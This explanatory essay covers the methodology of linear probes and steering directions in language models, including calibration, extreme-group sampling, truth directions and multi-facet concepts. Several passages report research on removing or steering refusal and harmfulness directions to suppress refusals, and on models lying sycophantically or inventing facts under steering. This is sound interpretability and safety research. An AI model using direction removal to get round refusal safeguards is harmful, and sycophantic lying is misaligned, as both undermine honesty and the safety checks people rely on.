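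The paper also reports the probes' calibration. A probe is calibrated if, for example, 70 per cent of the texts to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 are positive. The probes mostly underestimated the stakes relative to GPT-4o. Calibration was particularly poor on two datasets, one of doctor–patient conversations and one of social media posts about mental health. McKenzie and colleagues attribute the poor calibration on the conversations to the small number of texts. For the posts, they conclude that the probes failed to learn the concept robustly. Even if a probe were perfectly calibrated on these test sets, an output of 0.5 would mean that half of the texts with that output were clearly high-stakes and half clearly low-stakes, so it could not be read as "moderate stakes".

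McKenzie and colleagues say the probes do worse on conceptually ambiguous datasets, where human annotators also agree less. On Aya Redteaming, two annotators' scores for the same text differed by 2.1 points on average, and the probes' AUROC was 0.90. On Anthropic's collection of conversations about harmful requests, the scores differed by 1.4 points and the AUROC was 0.95. The low agreement on Aya shows that texts that were clear according to GPT-4o were not always clear to people.

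On the mental health posts, the probes did worse than almost all the language models used for comparison. Ambiguity doesn't explain this result, because pairs of annotators gave the same binary answer about 85 per cent of the time, one of the highest rates. These agreement rates are rough, since the annotators checked only 20 texts per dataset. The reason for the poor result is unknown, according to the paper, but there were false alarms on very short posts without context and on posts that mix despair with polite or hopeful phrases.

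### What extreme groups gain

Psychologists have compared groups from the extremes for more than a century. In 1900, Alfred Binet compared the five most intelligent children in a class of 32 with the six least intelligent. Preacher, Rucker and colleagues explain in *Use of the Extreme Groups Approach* that the method developed largely to save money. Researchers can give everyone a cheap test, then give an expensive one only to the people who scored at either end.

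The saving can be large. Let p be the share of cases selected at each end, z the distance of the cut-off from the mean in standard deviations, and h the height of the normal curve there. For a fixed number of selected cases, choosing extremes increases statistical power as much as multiplying the sample size by

V = 1 + zh/p

For the outer quarters, z is 0.674 and h is 0.318, so V is 1.86. A hundred texts from the outer quarters are therefore as useful for detecting a correlation as 186 from the whole range. If the true correlation is 0.20, drawing 100 texts from the outer quarters instead of the whole range raises the chance of detecting it from about 52 to about 79 per cent.

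This gain disappears if the researcher has already measured every case and then discards those in the middle. Preacher and colleagues cite a proof that removing cases cannot increase power if random error is the same across the range. They call the practice "post hoc subgrouping" and strongly advise against it.

The precision of a difference-in-means direction built from the extremes can be calculated under simple assumptions. Suppose that N texts have normally distributed ratings, and that the average activation moves along a straight line as the rating rises, with the same random scatter at every rating. If a researcher keeps a share p of the texts at each end, the two groups' mean ratings are 2h/p standard deviations apart, where h is the height of the standard normal density at the cutoff. Each group's mean activation comes from pN texts, so the direction's precision relative to a regression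 on all N ratings is 2h²/p. (A precision of 50 per cent means that twice as many texts are needed for the same accuracy.) If the researcher uses the selected texts' ratings instead of converting them to labels, the precision is 2pV, where V is the variance of those ratings after the full set has been scaled to variance 1.

| Texts used, out of 1,000 with ratings | Form of the data | Precision |
|---|---|---|
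| All 1,000 | Ratings | 100% |
| Outer quarters (500) | Ratings | 93% |
| Outer 27% at each end (540) | Binary labels | 81% |
| All 1,000, split at the median | Binary labels | 64% |
| Outer 10% at each end (200) | Binary labels | 62% |

With binary labels, precision is highest when p, the share of cases in each extreme group, is 0.27. This is the 27 per cent rule, which Preacher and colleagues trace to 1928. Psychologists derived it for detecting weak correlations. The best share for strong correlations is closer to 21 per cent, according to a later analysis.

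A researcher who must use binary labels therefore does better to discard the middle 46 per cent than to split all the texts at the median, but using all the ratings is better than either. Preacher and colleagues advise most strongly against converting the scores of extreme groups into two categories. In the table, this conversion lowers the precision for the outer quarters from 93 to about 81 per cent.

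Using extreme groups saves money when identifying the extreme cases costs less than the measurement that follows. In probing, the reverse is true, because human ratings are slow and expensive while computing an activation takes a fraction of a second. If researchers must rate every text to find the extreme ones, they have already paid for the expensive step. The method saves money only if clear cases are available without rating everything, for instance because a language model writes them on request. McKenzie and colleagues asked GPT-4o for clear cases, but they also discarded middling texts that it had already scored.

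### Inflated effect sizes

Extreme groups make a relationship look stronger than it is in the whole population. If the full-range correlation is r, the correlation among the selected cases is

r(extreme) = r√V / √(1 − r² + r²V)

Suppose a probe's score correlates with formality ratings at 0.40. For the outer quarters, the numerator is 0.40 × 1.363 = 0.545 and the denominator is √(0.84 + 0.16 × 1.86) = 1.066. The correlation rises to about 0.51, and the shared variance from 16 to 26 per cent, although the probe is the same. An inverse formula can recover the full-range correlation, but Preacher and colleagues had not seen it used in any recent study of extreme groups.

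AUROC rises in the same way. If a probe's score and the ratings are jointly normal and correlate at 0.60, the AUROC is about 0.78 for a median split, 0.90 for the top and bottom quarters, and 0.96 for the top and bottom tenths. An AUROC of 0.92 on the top and bottom quarters would correspond to about 0.80 on a median split of all the texts. The high-stakes filter used fixed scores rather than quarters, so 0.80 is not an estimate for those probes, but comparing their AUROC with that of a probe tested on unfiltered data would still be misleading.

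Selecting texts by their ratings inflates some measures, but the average change in activation per rating point stays the same if the relationship is linear. Researchers can therefore report how far the activation moves per point of formality without correction.

### What happens between the ends

The calculations above assume a straight line, and extreme groups cannot test that assumption. Suppose that five equally large groups of texts have ratings from 1 to 5. The table shows three ways in which their average scores along a concept direction might change:

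| Rating | Steady rise | Flat middle | Reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A researcher who uses only the texts rated 1 and 5 sees the average score rise from 0 to 4 in all three cases. Across all five groups, the averages correlate with the ratings at 1.00, 0.89 and 0.60. In the last case, the scores put the three middle groups in reverse order. This could happen if the direction responds both to polite phrases, which are most common in the second group and then become rarer, and to legal vocabulary, which occurs only in the most formal group. Adding the texts rated 3 would not reveal the problem, because their average is 2 in every column. The researcher would also need texts rated 2 or 4.

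Middling texts may also lie away from the line between the extremes. If the two ends have average activations of (0, 0) and (4, 0) and the middle group has (2, 3), the direction is (4, 0) and the middle group gets a κ of 0, as expected. But moving a very formal text's activation halfway towards informality would take it to (2, 0), where there may be no real texts.

Preacher and colleagues advise against extreme groups whenever a curved relationship is a real possibility. They discuss a less drastic design that oversamples the extremes but still collects some cases from the middle. For a probe, it would also help to test on the middling texts, even if the training set leaves them out.

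### Cleaner labels and fewer confounds

The best argument for clear extremes is that their labels are less likely to be wrong. McKenzie and colleagues found that GPT-4o's scores differed from those of human annotators by 1.57 points on average. If such differences are normally distributed and equally large across the scale, a person would give 5 or less to about 40 per cent of the texts that GPT-4o scored 6, but 3 or less to only about 1 per cent of the texts that it scored 8.

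Preacher and colleagues simulated two measurements of 1,000 cases, with a correlation of 0.80, and divided each measurement into a low quarter, a middle half and a high quarter. Of the 500 cases that were extreme the first time, 154 were in the middle the second time, but only one had moved to the opposite end. With a median split, about 20 per cent of the cases would have changed sides. So almost a third of the "clear" cases may not look clear on a second rating, but their binary labels would hardly ever reverse.

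Preacher and colleagues reject the claim, sometimes used to defend extreme groups, that measurements in the middle are less reliable. They calculated the reliability of a test with 15 yes-or-no questions of mostly medium difficulty, where reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. It was 0.42 within the middle half of the people and 0.35 within each outer quarter, so the test distinguished people in the middle slightly better. For both outer quarters together it was 0.88, but only because combining two distant groups increases the real differences.

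A person's yes-or-no answers are unstable near their threshold, so a single answer about a borderline text is unreliable. The total of many answers can still separate one borderline text from another. Discarding borderline texts is therefore reasonable when each text has only one vote, but it throws away useful information when each has ten ratings.

Using extremes can also reduce the influence of confounds, which are other differences between the positive and negative texts. Suppose all the positives come from one website and all the negatives from another, and this difference shifts the activations at right angles to the true formality direction, half as far as one standard deviation of formality shifts them along it. With a median split, the two groups are 1.60 standard deviations apart in formality, so the estimated direction tilts about 17 degrees away from the true one. With the outer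 quarters, they are 2.54 apart and the tilt is 11 degrees.

Choosing extreme examples reduces a confound's influence on the direction only if the confound stays the same size. If length increases steadily with formality, then choosing extremes increases the differences in formality and length by the same factor, and the direction remains just as tilted toward length. Choosing extremes also gives more influence to features that occur only at the ends of the scale, such as the stock phrases of treaties.

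The high-stakes texts had confounds of this kind. A classifier that only counted words was 88.9 per cent accurate on the training data. Words such as "crisis" and "emergency" indicated high stakes, and "minor", "delightful" and "whiskers" indicated low stakes. McKenzie and colleagues removed the texts with the most confounding words, but some confounding remained. Their probe flagged a harmless message about someone using the emergency exit doors to collect a food delivery, and stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency". Clear cases are easy to label partly because they contain such words, so a probe trained only on clear cases is less likely to learn anything subtler.

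### Directions from the boundary

The opposite approach uses the examples that are hardest to separate. *Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) pairs activations for one concept with nearby activations for another. Each pair consists of an activation and its nearest neighbour in the opposite class. The first activation must also be the nearest neighbour of some activation in that class, though not necessarily of its partner. The method subtracts one activation in each pair from the other, scales the differences to length 1, and finds the vector that points most nearly in the same direction as all of them.

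Walker tested the method on a small network that recognises handwritten digits, treating each digit as a concept, and compared it with concept activation vectors. In almost every case, a small step along the boundary vector raised the network's output for the target digit more than a step along the concept activation vector did. It also lowered the output for the original digit more. When the vector from one digit to a second was added to the vector from the second to a third, the sum resembled the direct vector from the first to the third more often with boundary vectors than with concept activation vectors.

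One possible reason is that close neighbours are natural contrast pairs. The 0 whose activation is nearest to a particular 8 probably has a similar slant and thickness, so these features mostly cancel out. Another possibility is that the vectors fit a few boundary pairs too closely. Walker found that the vectors also worked on digits away from the boundary, which counts against overfitting in the small network. But in a larger network that classifies photographs, the number of boundary pairs fell in later layers, and Walker acknowledges that overfitting may be a limitation there.

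These results don't show that borderline cases are the best examples to use for a graded concept. "Boundary" here refers to distances between activations, and a digit near the boundary may still be easy for people to read. An 8 and a 0 are also different digits however close their activations are. If the concept is formality and the cut-off is 3, the nearest neighbours might be a newsletter rated 2.9 and a memo rated 3.1. They differ by only 0.2 in formality, so most of the difference between their activations would come from something else. Walker also did not compare boundary vectors with the difference in means.

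### When clean pairs give an unreliable direction

Braun's multiple-choice pairs avoid most of these problems because the two texts differ only in the answer. But steering with vectors computed from these pairs works well for some behaviours and badly for others. Tan and colleagues had earlier found that a steering vector often pushes individual answers in the wrong direction. To find out why, Braun compared 36 datasets, each about a different behaviour, and tested each dataset's vector on 500 prompts not used to compute it.

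Steering was more reliable when the differences within the pairs pointed in similar directions. Braun measured this with the cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the steering vector, which is the mean of the differences. The similarity is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Two pairs that both have a difference of (1, 0) give a steering vector of (1, 0) and an average similarity of 1. Two pairs with differences of (1, 2) and (1, −2) give the same steering vector, but it describes neither pair well, and the average similarity is only 0.45.

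The other predictor was how far apart the positive and negative activations lay along the steering vector, relative to their spread:

d′ = |m⁺ − m⁻| / √((v⁺ + v⁻)/2)

Here m⁺ and m⁻ are the mean positions of the two groups along the vector, and v⁺ and v⁻ are their variances. The groups did not overlap for the behaviours that were easiest to steer, but they overlapped considerably for the hardest.

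Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single straight direction poorly approximates how the network represents the behaviour. The evidence consists of correlations across datasets for one layer of one model, so it does not establish the cause. But both measures, similarity and d′, are easy to compute from activations the researcher already has, and a low similarity is a useful sign that the average combines several different directions. d′ needs more care with graded concepts, because discarding the middle of the scale raises it, just as it raises a correlation.

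The number of pairs was probably not the main problem. For most datasets, a vector built from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with one built from 500, though the 150 pairs were a subset of the 500, which inflates the similarity. The wording of the pairs had more effect on the direction. Braun tried seven ways of building them, for example by adding instructions or worked examples that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. The resulting vectors pointed in distinctly different directions for the same behaviour but steered about equally well. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a researcher has found the one direction that represents a concept.

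## One label for a concept with several dimensions

A label for danger combines at least three things: how severe the harm would be, how likely it is, and who would suffer it. These can vary separately. A lightning strike is severe but unlikely, while sunburn on a beach is likely but mild. If a researcher labels texts about both as dangerous, a linear probe is trained to put them on the same side of one boundary, and the direction it learns depends partly on how many texts of each kind the training set contains.

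### How the training set weights the facets

For the difference in means, the dependence is easy to derive. Suppose that texts with no danger in them have an average activation of μ₀, and that facet k, when present, moves the average activation by a vector d_k, whatever other facets are present. If a share π_k of the positives and a share ρ_k of the negatives have the facet, the two class means are μ₀ + Σ π_k d_k and μ₀ + Σ ρ_k d_k. Subtracting one from the other gives

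s = Σ (π_k − ρ_k) d_k

The direction is therefore a weighted sum of the facet directions, where each facet's weight is how much more common it is among the positives than among the negatives. When the negatives have none of the facets, the weights are the shares π_k. A facet that is equally common in both classes gets zero weight, even if it is part of what people mean by the word.

In a hypothetical dataset, 80 per cent of the dangerous texts describe a threat to the user and 20 per cent describe a threat to someone else. No text describes both, and the negatives describe neither. If the two facets move the activation by (1, 0) and (0, 1), then s is (0.8, 0.2), or about (0.97, 0.24) when scaled to length 1. A typical text about a threat to the user then scores 0.97, while one about a threat to someone else scores 0.24, although both are labelled 1. A cut-off halfway between the class means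 would be at 0.41, so the probe would miss most threats to other people.

This is hard to see from the overall AUROC. If activations scatter around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every direction, the AUROC is above 0.99 for threats to the user and 0.75 for threats to others, but 0.95 for all the positives together.

A trained classifier can weight the facets more evenly. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, least squares on the same data gives a direction of about (0.81, 0.58), and the AUROC for threats to others rises to 0.95. Least squares gives less weight to differences within a class, and here the positives differ mainly in which of the two facets they have.

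A text's score along s depends on the size of each facet's shift as well as its frequency. When the facet directions are at right angles, a text with only facet k has a score proportional to π_k|d_k|². If threats to the user moved the activation three times as far as threats to others, texts with threats to the user would score nine times as high, even with equal numbers of each.

Merging facets does less harm when their directions overlap. If the shifts are equal in length, the split is 80/20 and the directions have a cosine similarity of c, the rarer facet's score is (0.8c + 0.2)/(0.8 + 0.2c) times the common one's. This ratio is a quarter when c is 0, two thirds when c is 0.5 and 88 per cent when c is 0.8. If c is below −0.25, the ratio is negative, and the probe ranks texts with the rarer facet below harmless ones.

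### Truth and the word "not"

The truth of simple factual statements looks like a single property, but probes trained only on affirmative statements fail on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, set out to explain why. They took true and false statements on six topics, such as which country a city is in, and added a negated version of each. They then modelled the activation at the end of a statement as

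a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. Moving along t_G leads towards truth whether or not a statement is negated. Moving along t_P leads towards truth only in affirmative statements, and towards falsehood in negated ones.

The mixture formula applies here too. If a share q of the training statements is affirmative, and half of each kind are true, the difference in means is proportional to t_G + (2q − 1)t_P. If affirmative and negated statements are equally common, the t_P term cancels. If all the statements are affirmative, the direction is t_G + t_P, and the gap between true and false negated statements along it is proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². The probe then cannot separate true negated statements from false ones if the two vectors are equally long,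 and it classifies true negated statements as false if t_P is longer.

Bürger and colleagues found that, at layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, the affirmative direction did not accurately separate true from false negated statements, while t_G separated true from false with an AUROC of 0.98. They found no other major dimension when they added German translations and statements containing "and" or "or". They claim only that truth has at least two dimensions, since other kinds of statement might add more.

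The lengths of the two vectors depend on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements at every layer of the related Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, the probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated statements, so they ranked nearly every true one below the false ones. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33 per cent. In the middle layers, t_G came to account for the larger share, and the probes began to work on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the network's processing rather than a universal property of truth directions. According to *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), a study of small language models, the adequacy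 of one direction also depends on how many of the facts the model can produce. The fewer it can produce, the more a full linear probe outperforms a single axis.

A binary label can also group different kinds of negatives together. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) labels statements true, false or neither, where "neither" means the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation. A label that only separated true statements from all others would put known falsehoods and unfamiliar claims in the same class.

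Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared five types of truth in Llama-3.3-70B: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical statements. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others but failed on sycophantic lying (AUROC of about 0.55), in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the datasets did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as evidence that a general truth direction exists alongside more specific ones.

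A direction can detect every facet of a concept without corresponding to anything the facets share. In the example of the two threats, the direction (0.71, 0.71) detects each with an AUROC of 0.98, although their own directions are at right angles. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility about their general direction because it worked poorly for steering. In a smaller model, moving activations along most of the specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers over wrong ones, while moving them along the general direction reduced it. The effects were small, and the test covered only factual questions.

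### Harmfulness, refusal and missing knowledge

Safety researchers often compare activations for harmful and harmless requests. A chat model refuses most of the harmful ones, so the label mixes the harmfulness of the request with the model's refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) separated the two by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. At the last token of the request, accepted harmful requests had activations closer to those of other harmful requests. At the last of the formatting tokens that follow the request, their activations were closer to those of accepted harmless requests.

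Zhao and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. On Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them averaged about 0.1. That alone is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal separately, since directions from different positions might differ for other reasons. Their steering experiment is stronger evidence. They added a question to each harmless request, asking the model to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Steering along the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left them at "No". The harmfulness directions also varied between categories of risk, so "harmful" may be too broad for one direction.

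A model may also decline to answer because a question is ambiguous or because it doesn't know. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, computed a separate difference in means for ambiguous questions, questions beyond the model's knowledge and harmful requests. Each came from 64 pairs that shared a template. For example, one pair asked who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that does not exist. In Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, the most effective steering directions had these cosine similarities:

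| Causes of abstention compared | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity and missing knowledge | 0.16 |
| Missing knowledge and harm | 0.19 |
| Ambiguity and harm | 0.09 |

The directions come from layers 20, 19 and 17, so some of the difference between them may come from the layers rather than the causes. Steering still showed some overlap between the causes. When Itai and colleagues subtracted the harm direction while the model answered a question about an invented film character, the model stopped expressing doubt and made up an actress. Steering along the ambiguity direction changed how often the model declined questions beyond its knowledge but not how often it declined harmful requests, while steering along either of the other two directions affected the model's responses for all three causes.

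Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, found much more overlap between refusals for missing knowledge and refusals for harm. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts on the same topic and in the same form. Each set had an unanswerable request, an unsafe request and an acceptable version of each. In six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal had cosine similarities between 0.70 and 0.79.

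Several differences between the studies could explain the gap between 0.19 and 0.70. Son and colleagues compared directions at the same layer, and chose the layer where the directions were most similar. They also kept only sets in which all six models refused both problem requests and answered both acceptable ones, so both directions include the shift from answering to refusing. Itai and colleagues' model answered some questions it should have declined, so their directions contain less of this shift. In the 80/20 mixture, the rarer facet would score 42 per cent as high as the common one if the cosine were 0.19, and 81 per cent as high if it were 0.70.

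### Circles and regions

Each facet discussed so far has its own direction, so a researcher could recover the facets by fitting more directions. Some concepts, however, have no "more" or "less". *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports that language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and the months of the year in another. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles in calculations such as finding which day comes two days after Saturday.

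A single direction loses part of a circle. Suppose that the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and a researcher labels Saturday and Sunday as "weekend". The difference in means points midway between them and gives these scores:

| Days | Score |
|---|---|
| Saturday, Sunday | 0.90 |
| Monday, Friday | 0.22 |
| Tuesday, Thursday | −0.62 |
| Wednesday | −1.00 |

The AUROC is 1, but the scores do not distinguish Monday from Friday. A linear probe would do worse on a label for "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because no straight line separates those days from the other four on the circle. To represent all seven days, a probe needs two scores, one for each axis of the plane.

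A smooth curve through the averages of several categories is not enough to show that the points between them represent intermediate values, such as late Monday evening for a point between Monday and Tuesday. The 2024 paper found that the circles respected a continuous notion of time, but Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this for weekdays in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They moved activations around the circle in equal steps at an early layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The model's output changed little near each day and quickly in between, so the days behaved like seven separate states. Stating a time of day shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" shifted it by a similar amount. Moving an activation towards the next day also had almost no effect on the hour the model predicted for a train's departure.

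Another way to handle a concept without a single direction is to use a curved boundary instead of a straight one. *Concept Activation Regions* (2022) generalises concept activation vectors in this way, and reports that the resulting regions describe the spread of a concept's examples better and give explanations that agree better with human annotations. If formality runs along a line, a region could include both very formal and very casual texts under the label "unusual style", which a single direction cannot do.

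A probe with a curved boundary still does not separate the concept's facets. It could recognise every kind of danger yet give the same output for a threat to the user and a threat to a bystander. A curved boundary also provides no single direction for steering.

### Testing for merged facets

The most direct test is to train a probe on one facet of the concept and apply it to another. A researcher might train a probe on threats to the user and apply it to threats to other people, with harmless texts on matching topics as negatives in both sets. The test should be run both ways, because the results can differ. In Son and colleagues' experiment, probes trained on unsafe requests classified unanswerable ones with an accuracy of 0.80 to 0.86, but probes trained on unanswerable requests classified unsafe ones with an accuracy of only 0.58 to 0.63. Reporting AUROC beside accuracy would help to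 locate the problem. If AUROC stays high while accuracy falls, the probe's direction still separates the classes and only the cut-off needs to change.

Probes can transfer poorly even when a common direction exists, as Ying and colleagues' joint probe showed. Poor transfer may also reflect something other than a difference in facets. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a country, and it had an AUROC of 0.57 on the same task with five cities. A probe trained on the five-city task reached 0.82. Both tasks concern the same facts, but the longer list requires the model to count.

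Researchers can also compare the directions themselves. The ordinary cosine treats every dimension alike, including those in which the activations hardly vary. Ying and colleagues therefore weighted it by the covariance matrix Σ of the test activations:

cos_Σ(u, v) = uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu · vᵀΣv)

The weighted cosine between two probes' directions is the correlation between their scores on the test data. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.80. If the activations are uncorrelated across the two axes, with a variance of 100 along the first and 1 along the second, the weighted cosine is 0.83, so the probes rank most texts similarly. Across pairs of truth datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98 per cent of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56 per cent for the ordinary cosine. The two directions should come from the same layer and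 token position. Two probes trained on random halves of one facet's data should serve as a baseline.

The most informative test is a multi-output probe, which predicts each facet separately from the same activation:

p_k = σ(w_k·h + b_k)

For danger, the probe's outputs might be "severe", "likely", "threatens the user" and "threatens someone else". If such a probe can distinguish severe from likely harms on held-out texts, the activations contain a distinction that the single label removed. Training it requires a label for every facet and texts in which one facet is present without another. If the harms labeled severe are exactly those labeled likely, the two outputs have identical labels. The 17 factors used to generate the high-stakes dataset of McKenzie and colleagues would be a natural starting point, but a text may not closely reflect the factors in its prompt.

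### When a composite is the goal

A monitor for a chat model has to produce one decision, and the person using it may not care which dimension caused an alarm. In ordinary speech, "dangerous" already combines several considerations, just as "proficient" in a language describes speakers who differ in fluency, accuracy and vocabulary. A single score is reasonable in such cases.

Some evidence from steering supports this view. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed directions for 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, unclear questions and requests that treat the model as a person. Cosine similarities between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless prompts in much the same proportion, and the choice of direction mainly affected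 how the model phrased its refusal.

Removing a direction had less uniform effects. After Joad and colleagues removed the safety direction, the model still refused about 30 to 50 per cent of prompts in the categories unrelated to safety. Removing a direction built from prompts sampled in turn from all 11 categories suppressed refusals much more broadly. A composite direction can therefore work, but its effect depends on which facets went into it and in what proportions.

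Researchers should choose those proportions and state them. Otherwise the dataset determines the weights, and one with four times as many threats to users as to bystanders will produce a probe that gives less weight to threats to bystanders. Bürger and colleagues avoided this by using equal numbers of statements from each topic, and of affirmative and negated statements. To give facet k a weight of α_k in an existing dataset, a researcher can multiply the contribution of each positive that has only that facet by α_k/π_k. For equal weights and an 80/20 split, each common example counts 0.625 times and each rare one 2.5 times, which changes the difference in means from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.5, 0.5).

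This correction does not account for facets that move the activation by different distances. It is safer to train one probe per facet, put the scores on a common scale and add them up with the chosen weights. The weights can then be changed without retraining the probes.

A weighted sum may still be the wrong rule. Suppose that severity and likelihood both run from 0 to 1:

| Situation | Severity | Likelihood | Average | Product |
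|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning on a walk home | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Sunburn on a beach | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| A fall from a wobbling ladder | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.30 |

With equal weights, the three situations are equally dangerous. Multiplying the two facet scores, which comes closer to the expected harm, makes the ladder three times as dangerous as the lightning. Someone who mainly wants to prevent deaths might ignore differences in likelihood above some minimum and rank the lightning first. A researcher can apply all three rules to the same two scores, but cannot switch between them with only a binary label for "dangerous".

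## Whether a probe trained on binary labels tracks degree

Researchers often read a probe score as an amount. *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict* (2025), which uses language models to simulate hostility between groups, describes projections onto a threat vector as the degree to which an input aligns with the concept. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) interpret one of their scores as both how active a concept is in a sentence and how confident the model is. Amount and confidence can differ in a probe's score, as they can in an annotator's label.

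### What a logistic score estimates

In a logistic probe, the score plus the constant, w·h + b, is the log-odds that the label is 1, ln(p/(1 − p)). A value of 0 means even odds, and a value of 2 means odds of about 7 to 1 that the label is 1.

To see how log-odds differ from degree, suppose that an activation has a single entry, x, which rises with formality. Half of the texts have the label "formal", and their values of x are normally distributed with mean m and variance v. The other half have mean −m and the same variance. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities:

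ln(p/(1 − p)) = [(x + m)² − (x − m)²] / 2v = 2mx/v

With means of ±1 and a variance of 1, the log-odds are 2x. If a researcher drops the texts in the middle and the remaining ones have means of ±2 and a variance of 0.5, the log-odds become 8x, although each remaining text's activation is unchanged.

| x | Probability of "formal", all texts | Probability of "formal", clear cases only |
|---|---|---|
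| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.88 | above 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.98 | above 0.99 |

The probability for a text at x = 0.25 rises from 0.62 to 0.88, although the text's formality doesn't change. Both probabilities are correctly calibrated for the sets of texts they come from, so good calibration on binary labels is no evidence that a probe measures degree.

The fourfold increase in slope comes from the round numbers in the example. If x and the formality ratings are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, training on the outer quarters instead of a median split makes the log-odds about 1.8 times as steep near the boundary. With a correlation of 0.9, it makes them about 2.5 times as steep.

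The share of positives in the training set also shifts every text's log-odds by the same amount. In the governance dataset that Hazenoot and colleagues used, 538 of 2,000 sentences are positive. This lowers every sentence's log-odds by 1.0 compared with a balanced set, so a score of 0 does not mark the middle of the concept.

Probabilities also bunch near 0 and 1, so in the last column of the table, a text at 1 and a text at 2 look equally formal. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) found that when language models judged the quality of responses, scores based on their yes-or-no verdicts were mostly close to 0 or 1. For measuring degree, w·h is a better starting point because it has no upper or lower limit.

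### When the order is right

These changes don't affect the order of the texts, since 2x and 8x rank them identically. The log-odds rank texts by degree if two conditions hold. First, a label of 1 must become more likely as degree rises. This fails for a label like "unusual style", which covers both very formal and very casual texts. Second, the activation must leave the same uncertainty about the degree of every text.

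Even a probe that estimates label probabilities perfectly can misrank texts by degree if some texts' ratings are harder to estimate from their activations than others. Suppose the cut-off for "formal" is a rating of 3. The best estimate of one text's rating from its activation is 3.4, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the best estimate for another text is 4, with a standard deviation of 1.5. If the errors are normal, the first text has a 98 per cent chance of being above the cut-off and the second a 75 per cent chance. The probe will therefore rank the first text higher, although the second is probably more formal.

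A linear probe must also have the right direction. Its scores will rank texts correctly when conditions such as Gaussian activations make it possible to recover that direction from cut-off labels. Otherwise, researchers have to check the ranking against graded ratings.

### Labels that a line can separate

If some direction separates the two classes perfectly, the labels do not determine the scale of the scores. For example, with one formal text at x = 1 and one informal text at x = −1, a probe with weight w and no constant has an average loss of ln(1 + e^(−w)). This is 0.31 for w = 1, 0.007 for w = 5 and 0.00005 for w = 10. A larger weight always gives a lower loss, so there is no best weight, and the final weight depends on when training stops.

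A penalty on large weights solves this problem, but the penalty then sets the scale. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) add α times the squared length of the weight vector to the average loss. For the two texts above, the best weight is about 1.2 when α is 0.1, 2.8 when α is 0.01 and 4.7 when α is 0.001. With these weights, the probe would give a third text at x = 0.25 a probability of 0.57, 0.67 or 0.76, respectively. Researchers usually choose α by how well the probe predicts binary labels on held-out data, as Wang and colleagues did, and that choice does not depend on how formal the third text is.

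Perfect separation is common in probing, so the difference between two scores often has no fixed meaning, even as log-odds.

### Binary scores against graded ratings

In *Beyond Labels*, Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best support for reading a probe's scores as amounts. They used embeddings, the vectors that a pretrained network assigns to whole images or words. They fitted a linear classifier to separate 21,979 landscape photographs into those rated above and below the median for beauty, and another to separate 23,625 photographs of faces into people under 30 and older people. An item's distance from the boundary increased roughly linearly with its beauty rating or age. Faces aged 35 and 70 had the same label, so the classifier recovered differences that were missing from the labels.

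The conditions were favourable, because the median split kept all the middling photographs and the datasets were large. The embeddings may also behave differently from the activations inside a language model. Still, the result shows that a binary label does not by itself prevent a probe from tracking degree.

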